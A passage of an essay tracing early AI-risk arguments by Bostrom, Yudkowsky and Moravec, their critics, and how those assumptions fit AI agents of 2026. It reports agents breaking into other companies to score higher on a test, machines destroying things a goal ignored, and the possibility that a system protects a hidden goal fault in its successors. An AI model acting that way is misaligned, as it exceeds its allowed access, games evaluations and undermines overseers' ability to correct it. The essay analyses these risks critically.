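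The softbot and Bostrom's solar-system calculator both achieve the stated goal but destroy something the goal didn't mention. Weld and Etzioni saw this problem without relying on a forecast of superhuman machines. Bostrom didn't cite them in either of his papers. In 2016, researchers including Dario Amodei revived the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going around it.

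The two approaches would probably have gained from each other. Listing what not to disturb seems hopeless for a machine that can do things its designers never thought of, which is why Yudkowsky wanted one that could correct its own goals. But for years neither he nor anyone else had such a machine to test his ideas on.

### What did the framing cost?

One drawback was haste. Bostrom ended his 2003 paper by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology because a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology couldn't do much to protect them from a superintelligence.

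Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent from superintelligence and 10 percent from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the other danger, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total is 28 percent. But if the extra time lets researchers halve the risk from superintelligence, the total falls to 19 percent, and waiting is slightly better. The choice therefore depends on how much safer extra time would make superintelligence, which Bostrom didn't estimate. The argument for building superintelligence first looks weaker now, because the self-copying nanotechnology he feared still doesn't exist.

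The warnings may also have encouraged people to build the machines. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive for teasing a critic, but it's plausible that some ambitious people who hear about the last invention anyone need make will try to make it.

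Bostrom's definition of existential risk also has a drawback. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain that he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that historical violence on a planetary scale counts only as a lesser kind of risk. Bostrom called world wars horrible, but also mere ripples from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Steve Fuller, a sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism, argued on the website of IEET, a think tank, that a disaster which kills many people but not everyone is much more likely than extinction. He also thought Bostrom treated risk only as a threat, when upheaval can open up opportunities, though only survivors could benefit from them.

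#### Is it a religion?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil had reproduced the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect to enter a new one in better bodies. In Moravec's version, people leave their failing biological bodies for computers, and mind eventually fills the universe. Adam Becker made a related criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025), treating such futures as attempts to escape death.

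The pattern fits the Yudkowsky of 1996 very well, with his Powers and his Interim Meaning of Life. It fits *Creating Friendly AI* less well, because an apocalypse has a guaranteed ending and Yudkowsky now thought that everything depended on whether some programmers got the goal system right. Some of the pattern remained in Bostrom's work. His list of what a superintelligence could do includes ending ageing and reviving people who had been frozen after death, and his futures tend towards either paradise or extinction.

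Yudkowsky rejects the comparison to religion. The journalist John Horgan introduced him in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* alongside a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and asked whether he was religious. Yudkowsky said no. A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, as people who warned of nuclear war could have pointed out. Geraci's pattern is a good reason to check whether people believe something because it comforts them, but we can't use it to predict what a machine with badly chosen goals would do.

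#### Who gets the attention?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym names seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism and the Extropians to effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, and argued that the same ideals drive both the companies racing to build general AI and many of those who warn against it. They said that existing systems exploit workers, take other people's data and concentrate power, while talk of a future machine's goals lets the companies avoid responsibility. They also argued that nobody can test a system for safety if it is meant to do everything. They recommended building systems with a definite purpose, which engineers can test as they test other products.

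I think the criticism about responsibility is largely right about the early texts. In 1999 Yudkowsky planned to evade regulators, and both he and Bostrom wrote much more about the machine's motives than about its owners'. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, covers much that they left out, including the Kenyan workers who read violent and sexual text for low pay so the company could filter it. Hao also describes how the company's enthusiasts and pessimists both believed in the enormous power of what they were building.

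The claim about attention is less certain. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about AI causing human extinction became more worried about it, but they didn't become less worried about bias or misinformation. These results are about the public and don't show how governments or foundations divide their money. Where an idea came from also doesn't determine whether it's correct. Many of the people most afraid of extinction now want to halt the companies' work. Rules such as outside testing and legal liability would help with both extinction risk and harms like bias and misinformation.

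### Which assumptions fit the AI systems of 2026?

The assumption that advanced AI would act as an agent has held up well. In 2003 nearly all software waited for instructions, but companies now give AI systems long tasks and let them choose the steps. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July to score higher on a test behaved much like Weld and Etzioni's softbot, except that they had to defeat security measures.

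These systems have nothing like Bostrom's clearly identified top goal. Engineers train a large network by rewarding some kinds of behaviour, and can't inspect it to find out what its goals are. It may not pursue any goal very consistently. His argument that a machine will protect its goal therefore applies to them only loosely. Yudkowsky asked what programmers should write into the goal system, but today's researchers have to find out what training has already put there. McCluskey's warning to Moravec in 1993, that nobody would know how to verify servility in a network, was closer to this problem than most of *Creating Friendly AI*.

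Moravec was partly right about inheritance. Because today's systems learned from human writing, they can discuss ethics sensibly, which someone thinking of the paperclip machine might not expect. But the agents that hacked other companies could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. As Bostrom said, a system can understand human values without acting on them.

So far, AI abilities have risen gradually, over several years and a long series of models, and AI research still depends on people for much of its progress. This could change without any single breakthrough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that ordinary improvements in AI software could feed back into AI research and rapidly accelerate it. It also warns that rules based on counting chips would quickly go out of date, because better software would get much more out of the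 same hardware.

There is also no single first machine. Several companies are at a similar stage, and they compete much as Vinge expected. They replace their models every few months, so a mistake in one design needn't be permanent, and researchers can study it before the next model is built. This gives researchers many of the trials that Bostrom thought they wouldn't have. They would lose that advantage if AI systems took over most of the training of their successors, because a system with a hidden fault in its goals might then pass the fault on, or even protect it.
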